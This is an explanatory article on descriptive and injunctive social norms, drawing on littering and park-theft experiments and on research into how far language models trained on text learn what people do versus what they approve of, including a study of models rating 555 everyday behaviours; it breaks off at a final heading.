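# Descriptive and injunctive norms in what language models learn from text

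## What people do and what people approve of

Social norms are the informal rules that govern behaviour in a group, such as how loudly to talk in a library or whom to tip. Social psychologists divide them into two kinds. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do in a given situation, or what others believe they do. An injunctive norm is what most people in the group approve or disapprove of in that situation, or are believed to approve or disapprove of. The two agree in a library, where most people talk quietly and most people approve of it. They may differ for littering, office gossip or driving slightly too fast.

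The distinction matters for language models, the programs behind chat assistants, because they learn from human writing, which contains both kinds of norm. People write down what they and others did, and they also praise, complain, make excuses and give advice. A model trained to continue such text may have learned what is usual, what people approve of, or some mixture of the two. If most employees round up their expenses and most also disapprove of doing so, an assistant that fills in expense claims in the usual way will do something its user's colleagues would object to. Writing is also an unrepresentative sample of what people do, because they rarely record what is routine (researchers call this reporting bias).

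### Focus theory

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) set out the two definitions in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* to answer critics who had called the idea of a norm vague, often contradictory and hard to test. They attributed the problem partly to the use of one word for two sources of motivation. A descriptive norm motivates people by serving as evidence, since something everyone is doing is probably sensible. An injunctive norm motivates people through the prospect of sanctions, meaning rewards or punishments from others. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren attributed the rest of the problem to the assumption that a norm is always in force. They argued that a norm guides conduct mainly when a person's attention is on it, and that when the two kinds conflict, behaviour should follow whichever is prominent at that moment.

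Their first test was in a hospital's parking garage. The researchers put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. There were no bins, so a driver could only take the paper along or drop it. The floor was clean for some visitors, and for others the researchers had littered it with wrappers, cigarette butts and paper cups. An accomplice walked towards each visitor and either dropped a handbill in plain view or just passed by. The state of the floor showed what people usually did there, and the falling handbill drew the visitor's attention to it.

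On the dirty floor, 32% of visitors littered when the accomplice only walked past and 54% when the accomplice dropped a handbill. On the clean floor, littering fell from 14% to 6%, although simple imitation would have raised it in both places. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the change on either floor alone was not. A later experiment in the same series, with 484 residents of a student dormitory, gave firmer support to the odd result on the clean floor. There, 10.7% littered in a clean mailbox area, compared with 3.6% when a single conspicuous watermelon rind lay in it. That part of the theory may still be fragile. *Social Norms*, a textbook chapter by Verdugo-Lauterio, Degollado-Cohen and colleagues, describes a 2021 replication which again found that a littered setting affects littering, but in which even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more.

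The experiments so far had varied only the descriptive norm. The idea for adding an injunctive norm came from a windy day when the rubbish in the garage blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody littered even after the accomplice did. Cialdini and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 127 visitors and a heavily littered floor, leaving the litter scattered for some and sweeping it into three piles for others. Swept litter still shows that people litter, but it also suggests that somebody disapproves. The dropped handbill went with a rise in littering from 33% to 45% when the litter was scattered, and a fall from 29% to 18% when it was swept. The two trends again differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant by itself.

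Follow-up work suggests that attention to the injunctive norm has the more consistent effect. In *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (1993), Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren reported that drawing people's attention to disapproval of littering reduced littering in both clean and littered surroundings, whereas drawing their attention to common practice had a much less general effect. In a second paper titled *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) ran three experiments with a total of 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it. Presumably nearly all of them already knew that littering is frowned upon, so knowing the norm was not enough to make them follow it.

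### The stolen wood

The best-known field test took place at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were stealing an estimated 14 tons of fossilised wood a year and the park posted signs saying so. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that such signs defeat their purpose, because lamenting that many people steal also informs visitors that theft is common. Over five weeks, they placed marked pieces of wood along three paths, 20 per path in each two-hour block, and rotated four signs among the entrances. In all, 2,655 visitors passed through.

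| What the sign conveyed | Kind of norm | Marked pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove wood (with a crossed-out picture of a visitor stealing) | Injunctive, worded negatively | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | Injunctive, worded positively | 5.33% |
| The vast majority of past visitors left the wood | Descriptive, worded positively | 5.00% |
| Many past visitors removed the wood | Descriptive, worded negatively | 7.92% |

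The negative wording was meant to sharpen attention, and it had opposite effects for the two kinds of norm. Theft was lowest with the sign with the request not to take wood and highest with the sign with the statement that many people had taken it. Each of these signs differed significantly from the other three combined.

The percentages represent losses of only 5, 16, 15 and 19 pieces of wood, out of 300 for each sign except the one about past thefts, which had 240 because rain stopped one session. The statistical tests counted each piece as a separate case, though one visitor may have taken several. Because every path had a sign, it is unclear whether the sign about past thefts raised theft or merely failed to lower it. The paper's abstract therefore goes further than the design allows when it describes that information as most likely to increase theft. The successful sign was a request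 from the park, and visitors had to infer that people in general disapprove. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a message about what people do and a message about what they should do can have quite different effects on the same conduct.

Verdugo-Lauterio and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 572 articles from 56 countries in which descriptive and injunctive norms had similar influence on environmental behaviour, so injunctive norms are not simply the stronger kind. Norms that people had internalised predicted the behaviour better than either.

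### Expectations about other people

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri draws a similar distinction in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), where she asks what must be true for a norm to exist. An empirical expectation is a belief about what other people will do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what other people think one ought to do. She argues that people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform if they hold such expectations. If enough of them stop expecting others to comply, they stop conforming too. Brushing one's teeth is therefore a habit rather than a social norm, however many people do it, because hardly anyone would stop on learning that their neighbours had.

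Bicchieri's two expectations match the "what others believe" half of the two definitions above. (She keeps the term "descriptive norm" for fashions and other patterns that people follow because others do; here it has the psychologists' wider meaning.) She also considers a person's own view of what ought to be done, which the littering experiments leave out. She imagines a country where bribery is widespread and tolerated, even though the law forbids it and many individuals condemn corruption. Knowing that a citizen condemns bribery is not enough to predict whether he will pay a bribe.

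Two of Bicchieri's observations matter for any person or system that learns norms from a record of behaviour. First, people mostly do not do what a norm forbids, and an observer cannot tell from the absence alone whether the act is prohibited or nobody ever wanted to do it. Second, a norm can shape behaviour even when nobody visibly complies with it. Bicchieri retells an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer who only counted acts of reciprocity would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity.

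Large numbers of people can also be wrong about what others approve of. In one form of this error, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a set of landlords who were asked about renting to unmarried couples. All of them were willing to do it, but on average they thought that only half of other landlords would be. An injunctive norm can therefore mean either what people actually approve of or what they believe others approve of. According to the same entry, often only the beliefs about others affect behaviour. Text in which landlords write about each other might well preserve the mistaken belief.

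### From common to approved

People are sometimes told what others approve of, but often they infer it from what others do. This is sensible because people generally try to avoid disapproval, so if many people do something openly, probably few object to it (Eriksson and Strimling, 2015).

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, run after a pilot, that measured how much people infer about approval and morality from how common a behaviour is. Online participants read short scenes about behaviours such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a colleague's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated from 0 to 100 whether most people would approve of each behaviour, how moral other people would think it, how moral they themselves thought it, and how likely they would be to do it. Later they read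 the same scenes again, but half of the participants were told that 20% of the people in the scene were doing it, and the other half were told 80%. They then rated the behaviours again, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings.

The combined analysis covers only the disreputable behaviours, because ratings of the admirable ones started near the top of the scale. Its effect sizes are values of d, the change in the average rating divided by the spread of the ratings. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

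| Rating | Change after learning that 80% do it | Change after learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would approve | 0.81 | −0.16 |
| Others think it moral | 0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| I think it moral | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| I would do it | 0.08 | −0.12 |

When participants learned that a behaviour was common, they changed their estimates of approval a great deal but their own moral views hardly at all. On the 100-point scale, those who heard "80%" and those who heard "20%" moved apart by 24 to 30 points on approval, depending on the study, and by 1 to 6 points on their own moral judgment. The response to "20%" may have been weaker partly because approval of cheating cannot fall very far.

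The gap in approval was widest for conventions and narrower for harm. Participants' own moral ratings of harmful acts and preferences fell slightly after either piece of news, so learning that most people in the scene did a harmful thing did not make it seem more moral to them. Deutchman and colleagues caution that they used an online convenience sample and that stated intentions may not match what people would do.

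Other researchers have found a closer tie between frequency and people's own morality. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015), in *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, found a strong link between "common" and "moral" using an implicit association test, a sorting task in which speed shows how closely people associate two ideas. Their participants inferred approval from frequency and frequency from approval, and mixed the two up when recalling what they had read. Information about frequency also shifted their own moral judgments. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found the same kind of shift in nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish acts were. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, analysed survey answers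 from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries about eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was more common also tended to think it more justified. Such answers cannot show which belief came first, and a person who cheats on taxes has a motive to believe both that cheating is common and that it is justified.

The studies disagree about whether hearing that a behaviour is common changes what people themselves think is right, but they agree that it changes what people think others approve of. That inference can depend on which group the behaviour is common in. In Goldring and Heiphetz's experiments in *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, participants expected a character to treat a behaviour as moral when it was common in the character's own group, and expected its frequency in another group to make no difference.

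Some statements about approval in a language model's training text must themselves be guesses, which the writers based on how often they had seen a thing done. Everyday words also help to blur the distinction between what is common and what is approved. The researchers Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe have argued that people's notion of the "normal" mixes the usual with the ideal.

### Common, approved of, right

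Some employees phone in sick when they are well to get a day off. An accurate count of false sick days would show how common this is. A poll would show whether colleagues approve of it, provided that it asked for their own opinions and not only their guesses about each other's. Neither would settle whether it is right. Somebody who thinks it wrong does not have to change her mind on learning that most of her colleagues do it, or that most see no harm in it, because she might think they are mistaken.

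Psychologists do not always distinguish injunctive norms from moral claims, which are claims about what is in fact right. Cialdini and colleagues wrote of "morally approved and disapproved conduct", and Eriksson and colleagues define an injunctive norm as what one is morally obliged to do. Conflating the two may do little harm in predicting behaviour, but it does more in judging a machine, because approval is itself a social fact. Groups have approved of discrimination against women and minorities, and an accurate report of their approval would have been a true statement only about those groups. Likewise, a language model that perfectly predicted what every community approves of would only have described the communities. Whether machines should also deliver moral verdicts is disputed.

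### Training, knowledge and conduct

In pretraining, a language model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each piece from the pieces before it. Nobody labels the text as good or bad, so the model learns to predict a confession, a sermon and a forum quarrel in the same way. This produces a base model, which plausibly continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, on ratings by people or other AI systems, or on written principles. Research papers often call the result an aligned model, a term that refers to this stage of training and does not mean that the model is safe.

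The stages of training matter here because post-training adds signals about which answers people prefer. If a finished assistant distinguishes what is common from what people approve of, it may have learned this from the pretraining text or from those later signals, and only a comparison with its base model can help show which.

Norm knowledge, the ability to state or predict a norm, is also distinct from norm following, which is conduct that fits the norm. A model might correctly answer that most people disapprove of deceiving a customer, then write a deceptive sales script when asked for one. People do much the same, as in the parking garage, so a test of either ability is poor evidence about the other.

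AI papers use the word "normative" in at least three senses. It can mean socially approved, in line with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, which describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. In work that draws on economics, it can mean prescribed by a theory of rational choice. If two strangers play a game once and each earns more by cheating whatever the other does, the normative choice for a player who cares only about his own earnings is to cheat, even though most onlookers may well approve of cooperating. In work on bias, "normative" can mean fair by a standard the researchers have stated. If the standard is equal representation, a model meets it by making half of the nurses in its stories men, whatever the proportion in real hospitals and whether or not most readers would want this.

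## How written text records conduct and approval

### Predicting the next word

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible over the whole training text:

L = Σₜ −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. Each term is a penalty that is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls.

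A model has to match the proportions in the text to keep the penalty low. Suppose that after some phrase the training text continues with "quietly" 70% of the time and "loudly" the other 30%. A model that gives "quietly" a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.76 (in natural logarithms), and one that gives it 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. The penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when the probability is exactly 0.7. Riis (2026) states the general result in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. A learner that minimises this penalty recovers the next-token probabilities of the published text if it is flexible enough to represent them, and otherwise learns the closest probabilities it can represent.

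In this way, the model learns how likely a piece of writing is, which is different from how often people do what the writing describes or how many people approve of doing it. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the probabilities of text would match the probabilities of events only if the training data consisted entirely of faithful reports and reported each kind of event as often as it happens. A model may still work out a good deal about frequencies and attitudes, since both help to predict what comes next in a story or a quarrel, but it has to infer them from writing that people produced for other purposes.

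### What people leave out

The main obstacle to inferring frequencies is reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), counted phrases in roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as frequent as "was on time". They also set mentions of crashes beside official figures for crashes in the United States:

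| Vehicle | Crashes in 2006 | Mentions in the text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column is the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes. It is useful only for comparing rows, because the web text covers more than one country and one year. How often people mention an act is roughly how often it happens multiplied by the chance that somebody writes about it, and in this table that chance varies by a factor of about 18,000.

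Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to people leaving out what they expect readers to know, a principle taken from the philosopher Paul Grice, and writing about what interests them. Murder and lateness both breach injunctive norms, so disapproval is probably one reason people write about an act. Success is probably another, since "won the race" was more than six times as frequent as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. People are least likely to write about conduct that nobody admires or minds.

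Some of the missing information gets into text indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" reveals that dropped glasses often break. Text can reveal norms in the same way. Someone who writes "he ate a whole curry on the bus and nobody said a word" evidently expected someone to comment, though the sentence contains no rule or condemnation.

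Early language models made only partial use of such clues. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current models. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do or undergo various things in a lifetime, and compared these estimates with the models' scores for words that could complete sentences such as "The person is ...". The models gave some probability to every action, even those the text hardly mentioned. They were more accurate than raw word counts on blinking and eating but less accurate on breathing and thinking, and they exaggerated dying even more than the text did. Overall, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real frequencies (zero for a perfect match) was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. The scores are a rough proxy, since the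 most frequent action isn't necessarily the most likely completion of "The person is".

More data may not fix the problem. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. Caption writers rarely mention what is absent, having no reason to add "there are no parrots" to a picture of a dog and a cat. In one collection of two billion captions, only about 0.1% contained a real negation. Models trained on such captions did badly on questions about what is absent, and for one family of models the researchers estimated that closing the gap by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing. Asking caption writers for negations did work. When people captioned 100 pictures under ordinary instructions, 2 captions contained a real negation, compared with 52 when the instructions requested it. Leading commercial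 models scored higher on the tests, but their makers do not disclose the training data that might explain why, and the ones tested date from 2024 or earlier. These results come from captions and may not carry over fully to models of text, but text about social life also leaves out the times when nothing noteworthy happened.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* by Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) provides more direct evidence on text models. They used ten large datasets about the US population, covering drug use, exercise, spending, arrests and other topics, to test whether models had learned the distributions. One question was whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana. The models performed poorly overall, and Plečko and colleagues conclude that models do not pick up real-world statistics naturally. The study did not isolate reporting bias as the cause. One of its methods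 infers a model's distribution from its probabilities for "yes" and "no", or from its answers when the same question is repeated. Wagner and Abend object to this practice in general, because a system trained to answer correctly should give its best guess every time. If 30% of people have done something, the best guess about a randomly chosen person is always "no". A model that had learned the true figure could therefore appear to have learned that it was zero.

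### Sentences that carry a norm

People also use different language to say how often something is done and whether they approve of it. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, Olson and Forbus (2022) separate testimony, which describes what happens, from commands, "should" statements and evaluations, which express what ought to happen. They also describe a child who sees her sister share a toy, which teaches her that people share, and hears their mother praise the sharing, which teaches her that people approve of it. Reports of sanctions such as praise are common in writing, so the table includes them too.

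| Form | Invented example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony | People rarely eat on the bus. | The descriptive norm |
| Command | Do not eat on the bus. | The injunctive norm |
| "Should" statement | You should not eat on the bus. | The injunctive norm |
| Evaluation | Eating on the bus is disgusting. | The injunctive norm |
| Report of a sanction | A man opened some noodles and the driver told him to put them away. | One act of eating, and one person's disapproval of it |

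Single words can mislead. "Must" may express a duty or only a practical necessity (a poisoner "must" obtain poison), and "can" may mean that something is allowed or merely possible. A command may also be indirect evidence about conduct, since companies rarely put up signs forbidding things that no passenger has tried. Each sentence in the lower four rows conveys the view of one writer or one driver, so to learn the group's view, a learner has to combine many such sentences and judge who wrote them.

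Olson and Forbus built a program that does this with hand-written rules. For each behaviour, it records separately how people evaluate it and how common it is, and it updates these records as new sentences arrive. They gave it 100 sentences, half about what people do and half about what they should do. The program recognised all of them as statements of norms and then answered all 94 test questions correctly. It also rejected 131 of 135 other sentences, including "Karli yelled in the library", which reports an act without stating a norm.

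The program shows that a system can keep the two kinds of norm apart when sentences express them outright. But the researchers wrote or simplified the sentences for that purpose, and much ordinary text is closer to the sentence about Karli. A language model also has no separate entries for the two kinds of norm. It learns from the command, the testimony and the story by the same rule, so it learns to distinguish them only if doing so helps it predict text.

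### An invented example: eating on the bus

Suppose one passenger eats a meal on 300 of 1,000 bus rides, and one other passenger notices each time. People write about 15 of these meals, and 10 of the 15 accounts express disapproval. Nobody writes about the 700 rides without food.

A learner that had only the accounts would find a meal in all 15 and might conclude that passengers always eat. If it also knew that there had been 1,000 rides, and assumed that nobody ate on the rides without an account, it would estimate 1.5%. The true figure is 30%. To work that out from the accounts, the learner would have to know that one meal in 20 leads to an account, which the accounts don't reveal.

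The same 15 accounts do not show whether most witnesses disapproved. Ten of them express disapproval, so if annoyed and untroubled witnesses were equally likely to write, the best estimate is that two-thirds disapproved. But annoyed people probably write more. Suppose that witnesses who objected described one meal in 10, and those who did not described one in 40. The 10 disapproving accounts would then represent 100 meals and the other five would represent 200. That again makes 300 meals, but only a third of the witnesses would have disapproved.

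The evidence about approval is still better than the evidence about frequency. The accounts show the learner that witnesses disagree about eating, whereas the rides without food went unrecorded. Other texts, such as a "no food" notice or an etiquette column, would add evidence about approval without showing how often people eat.

What a model reveals about either norm depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | What a good answer would reflect | In the example |
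|---|---|---|
| On the bus this morning, the man next to me ... | What people find worth writing about bus rides | Some incident, quite possibly a meal |
| Out of 100 bus rides, the number on which somebody eats is about ... | The descriptive norm | 30, though the accounts suggest far more |
| A woman unwrapped a kebab on the bus, and the passenger beside her ... | How people describe reactions to eating | Annoyance, about two times in three |
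| Out of 100 passengers, the number who mind when others eat is about ... | The injunctive norm | Unknown, because the accounts fit both a third and two-thirds |

The first and third prompts have the model continue a story, the task it learned in pretraining. The other two have it state a proportion, which Wagner and Abend regard as the sound way to get probabilities about the world from a language model, though they concede that models often do this poorly.

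Researchers also use shorter pairs of questions. For a dilemma about whether to report somebody's wrongdoing, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models "Do people report?" to elicit the descriptive norm and "Is it right to report?" to elicit the injunctive norm. The second question is more ambiguous than the first, because a model could answer it with what most people approve of or with a moral claim of its own. "Would most people approve of reporting?" would be closer to the definition of an injunctive norm.

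### Why counts of conduct cannot identify approval

A complete record of conduct would remove reporting bias, but it would not show whether people approve of the conduct. A camera on every bus, for example, would give the learner the right figure of 30%, but the same 300 meals could take place among tolerant passengers or among resentful ones who keep quiet.

The problem is clearest for things that nobody does. Two bus lines might each have a record of 1,000 rides and no meals. On one, passengers would be indignant if anybody ate. The other is a five-minute shuttle on which nobody has ever thought of eating, and nobody would care if someone did. Disapproval and lack of interest both predict a record without meals perfectly, so by Bayes' rule the record leaves the odds between them unchanged, and another million such rides would not help. Bicchieri's point about absent acts therefore holds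 even for a learner that has seen everything anybody did.

A learner can guess whether people approve of a behavior from how common it is, as people themselves do. But the guess depends on how the learner assumes frequency and approval are related, and it will be wrong when a behavior is common but disapproved of, or rare but approved of.

The argument applies to counts of how often people do something, but other conduct can be more informative. If a passenger hides her sandwich whenever the driver looks up, she probably expects disapproval. The reaction when somebody eats is also informative, so a learner that can act and be rebuked has an advantage over one that only watches. Even reactions may be hard to interpret. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who visits a restaurant for the first time and sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor while no adult responds. The silence suggests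 that the act is acceptable, but the newcomer cannot tell whether it is optional or expected.

Text provides some of the information that the counts lack. The line with indignant passengers may have a notice, and its passengers may have written down their opinions, while the shuttle will have neither. A learner that finds no remarks about a subject still cannot be sure that nobody has a view on it, because people may not write down a rule they all take for granted.

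### What gets published

Before a text reaches a model, somebody has usually decided to publish it and others have decided to leave it up. Riis describes this process with a mathematical model of simple programs that learn from a public body of text and add to it. When the programs publish whatever they generate, the text gradually loses its rarer forms and any structure longer than the few words the programs can consider. When a standard governs what they publish, richer structure can survive. In both cases, later learners inherit the word patterns of the published text and have no access to what was discarded.

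Riis calls the second kind of publication "normative", meaning that it rewards quality, correctness or novelty, which is not the same as social approval. The programs are also much simpler than today's language models, as Riis acknowledges. The general point still applies, and he suggests that for open-ended prose the filter may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences.

Members of a hypothetical forum write 50 polite replies and 50 rude ones, and the moderators delete 40 of the rude ones. Of the 60 replies left to train a model on, 83% are polite. None of them expresses approval of politeness, but the moderators' approval produced that proportion. From the replies alone, a model cannot distinguish the effect of moderation from a pattern in how members behaved.

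Moderation works against reporting bias. People write more about breaches than about ordinary good behaviour, which makes misconduct look more common than it is, but moderators remove some of the misconduct that takes place in writing itself. The balance varies by genre, with reporting bias the main distortion in a newspaper's crime pages and moderation the main one in a well-run help forum. A model trained on both might overestimate how often people commit murder and underestimate how often they insult each other.

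### Two opposed expectations

These considerations support two contrary predictions about what a model has learned by the end of pretraining.

One possibility is that a language model learns mostly regularities of conduct. Its training objective rewards matching what is frequent and contains no term for what is good, and the text usually doesn't label conduct as good or bad. Stories, news and personal accounts describe what people do, and predicting them well requires learning what people typically do next. If this is the main effect, a base model's judgments of approval should depend largely on how common a behavior is, and be wrong when common behavior is disapproved of or rare behavior is approved of. Only a further signal, such as people's ratings of its answers, would correct these errors.

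The opposite prediction is that text records approval better than conduct. People write advice, laws and complaints largely to say what others ought to do or to object to what they did, and seldom include a reliable count of how common the behavior is. Fiction writers reward and punish their characters, but their stories are a poor guide to how often things happen. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compares causes of death in films with US mortality statistics and finds that films strongly over-represent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents.

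Wagner and Abend warn against treating the spread of opinions in a population as the probability that something is true, since believing that the Earth is flat does not make it flat. An injunctive norm, however, concerns what people approve of, so the spread of opinions is what has to be estimated. A writer who complains about people eating on the bus may be badly wrong about how often they do it, but the complaint is good evidence that at least one passenger minds. If this reasoning is right, a base model should do well on questions about approval and worse on questions about frequency.

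The weak results on population statistics fit the second prediction, but Plečko and colleagues did not test how well the same models estimate approval of the same behaviours, so the comparison is incomplete. Text also does not represent everyone's approval equally. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that four leading models captured differences between societies poorly. When the prompt named no society, their answers most resembled those they gave for the United States. Prompting in local languages helped a little. The human ratings came from convenience samples, which may not represent each country well, but the result raises the question of whose approval a model has learned.

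The two predictions are easiest to tell apart by testing behaviours that are common but unpopular, or rare but admired, in models both before and after post-training. Both predictions could be true, because the first may hold for what a model does and the second for what it knows.

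## Predicting how appropriate 555 everyday behaviours are

Rulebooks don't cover most of what people find acceptable in a lift or at a family dinner, but a language model should still be able to estimate it if text records approval well. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this for the United States in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Their best model came closer to the average rating than any of the people whose ratings made up that average.

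### The test

The 555 scenarios pair each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations, following a method the psychologists Price and Bouffard introduced in 1974. The behaviours include belching, flirting, praying aloud and working on a laptop, and the situations include a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. The scenarios range from the ordinary (talking in a bar) to the outlandish (doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview).

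In January 2023, 555 US participants from an online panel each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario, although there would have been 50 if everyone had rated all of theirs. The average rating for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 points.

The models had a slightly different task, which was to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. The researchers asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August.

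| Model | R² | Average error, in points | Participants outperformed | Participants outperformed, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | between 0.82 and 0.91 | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could only answer in whole numbers. GPT-4.5 still did better than 553 of the 555 participants in that column.

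### How average error becomes a percentile

R² is the share of the variation in the human averages that a model's estimates account for. It measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the averages, so a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would still have a perfect R² of 1. The mean absolute error, which the table calls the average error, would catch the mistake:

MAE = (1/n) Σₛ |xₛ − mₛ|

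Here mₛ is the average human rating of scenario s, and xₛ is either the model's estimate or one participant's rating. The number of scenarios rated, n, is 555 for a model and 50 for a participant. The model's percentile is the percentage of participants whose error is larger than the model's. Some participants may have had harder scenarios than others, so Strimling and colleagues also compared the model with each participant on just that participant's 50 scenarios, and the results hardly changed.

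GPT-5 has the highest R² but a larger average error than GPT-4.5, so it ordered the scenarios better than GPT-4.5 did but placed them less accurately on the scale.

The comparison with people is tilted in the models' favour. Suppose that half of the participants rate eating on a bus at 3 and the other half rate it at 7. The average is 5, so every participant is two points away from it, though nobody has made a mistake. A model that answers 5 has no error. The real ratings also varied widely, since a standard error of 0.32 with 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of about two points. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a typical one would be about 1.6 points from the average. Much of the models' lead may therefore come from people's disagreement about what is appropriate rather than from ignorance of what others think.

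Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but argue that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they see as the common standard, and only partly their own taste. In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people did the same task as the models, estimating the norms for the same 555 scenarios. Six language models clearly outperformed the average person. The models' advantage therefore holds in a fairer test, although beating the average person is a weaker result than beating all 555 people in the original study.

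### The largest errors

The ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5's ratings were furthest from the human average are below, with the errors of all four models. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
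| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 3.22 | 1.14 | 3.30 | 1.97 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 3.19 | 2.22 | −1.20 | 3.07 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | 2.88 | 1.99 | 2.70 | 1.07 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
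| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 1.46 | 1.96 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 2.44 | 2.51 | −3.69 | 3.06 |

The newer models did not share GPT-4.5's worst error, which was on waving to a friend. On the other nine scenarios, they erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 27 cases. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Chance variation in the human averages adds a little to these correlations, because the researchers scored every model against the same averages, but a standard error of 0.32 in those averages would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

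Strimling and colleagues offer some explanations that they call speculative. Three of the models may have taken "read in church" to mean private reading during the service, while participants probably thought of hymns and prayers. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels may make kissing at the movies look more acceptable than it does to people sitting nearby.

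Rarity in text is another possible cause. People have little reason to write about waving to a friend from their own bedroom, or about a congregation following a hymn in a book, so reporting bias could leave a model with few examples to learn from. The study does not test this, because it does not measure how often each scenario appears in text. Some of the errors also don't fit this explanation well. The other three models were within about 1.1 points of the human average on waving, though they presumably learned from similar text. Reading in class is not a rare subject, yet Claude Sonnet 4 rated it at about 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 3, against a human average of almost 8. These two models may have interpreted it as a pupil secretly reading a novel during a lesson.

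A later comparison by three of the same researchers, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, gives the idea some indirect support. They asked four models how people in each of 90 societies would rate 150 scenarios. The models were best at identifying which societies were more accepting of kissing and flirting, and poor at it for talking or reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, this accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often people who saw a problem with the behaviour called it vulgar. One explanation they suggest is that people discuss vulgarity more openly in writing. They did not count mentions either, but others could do so with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traces that model's moral answers back to passages in its training data.

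### Approval or frequency

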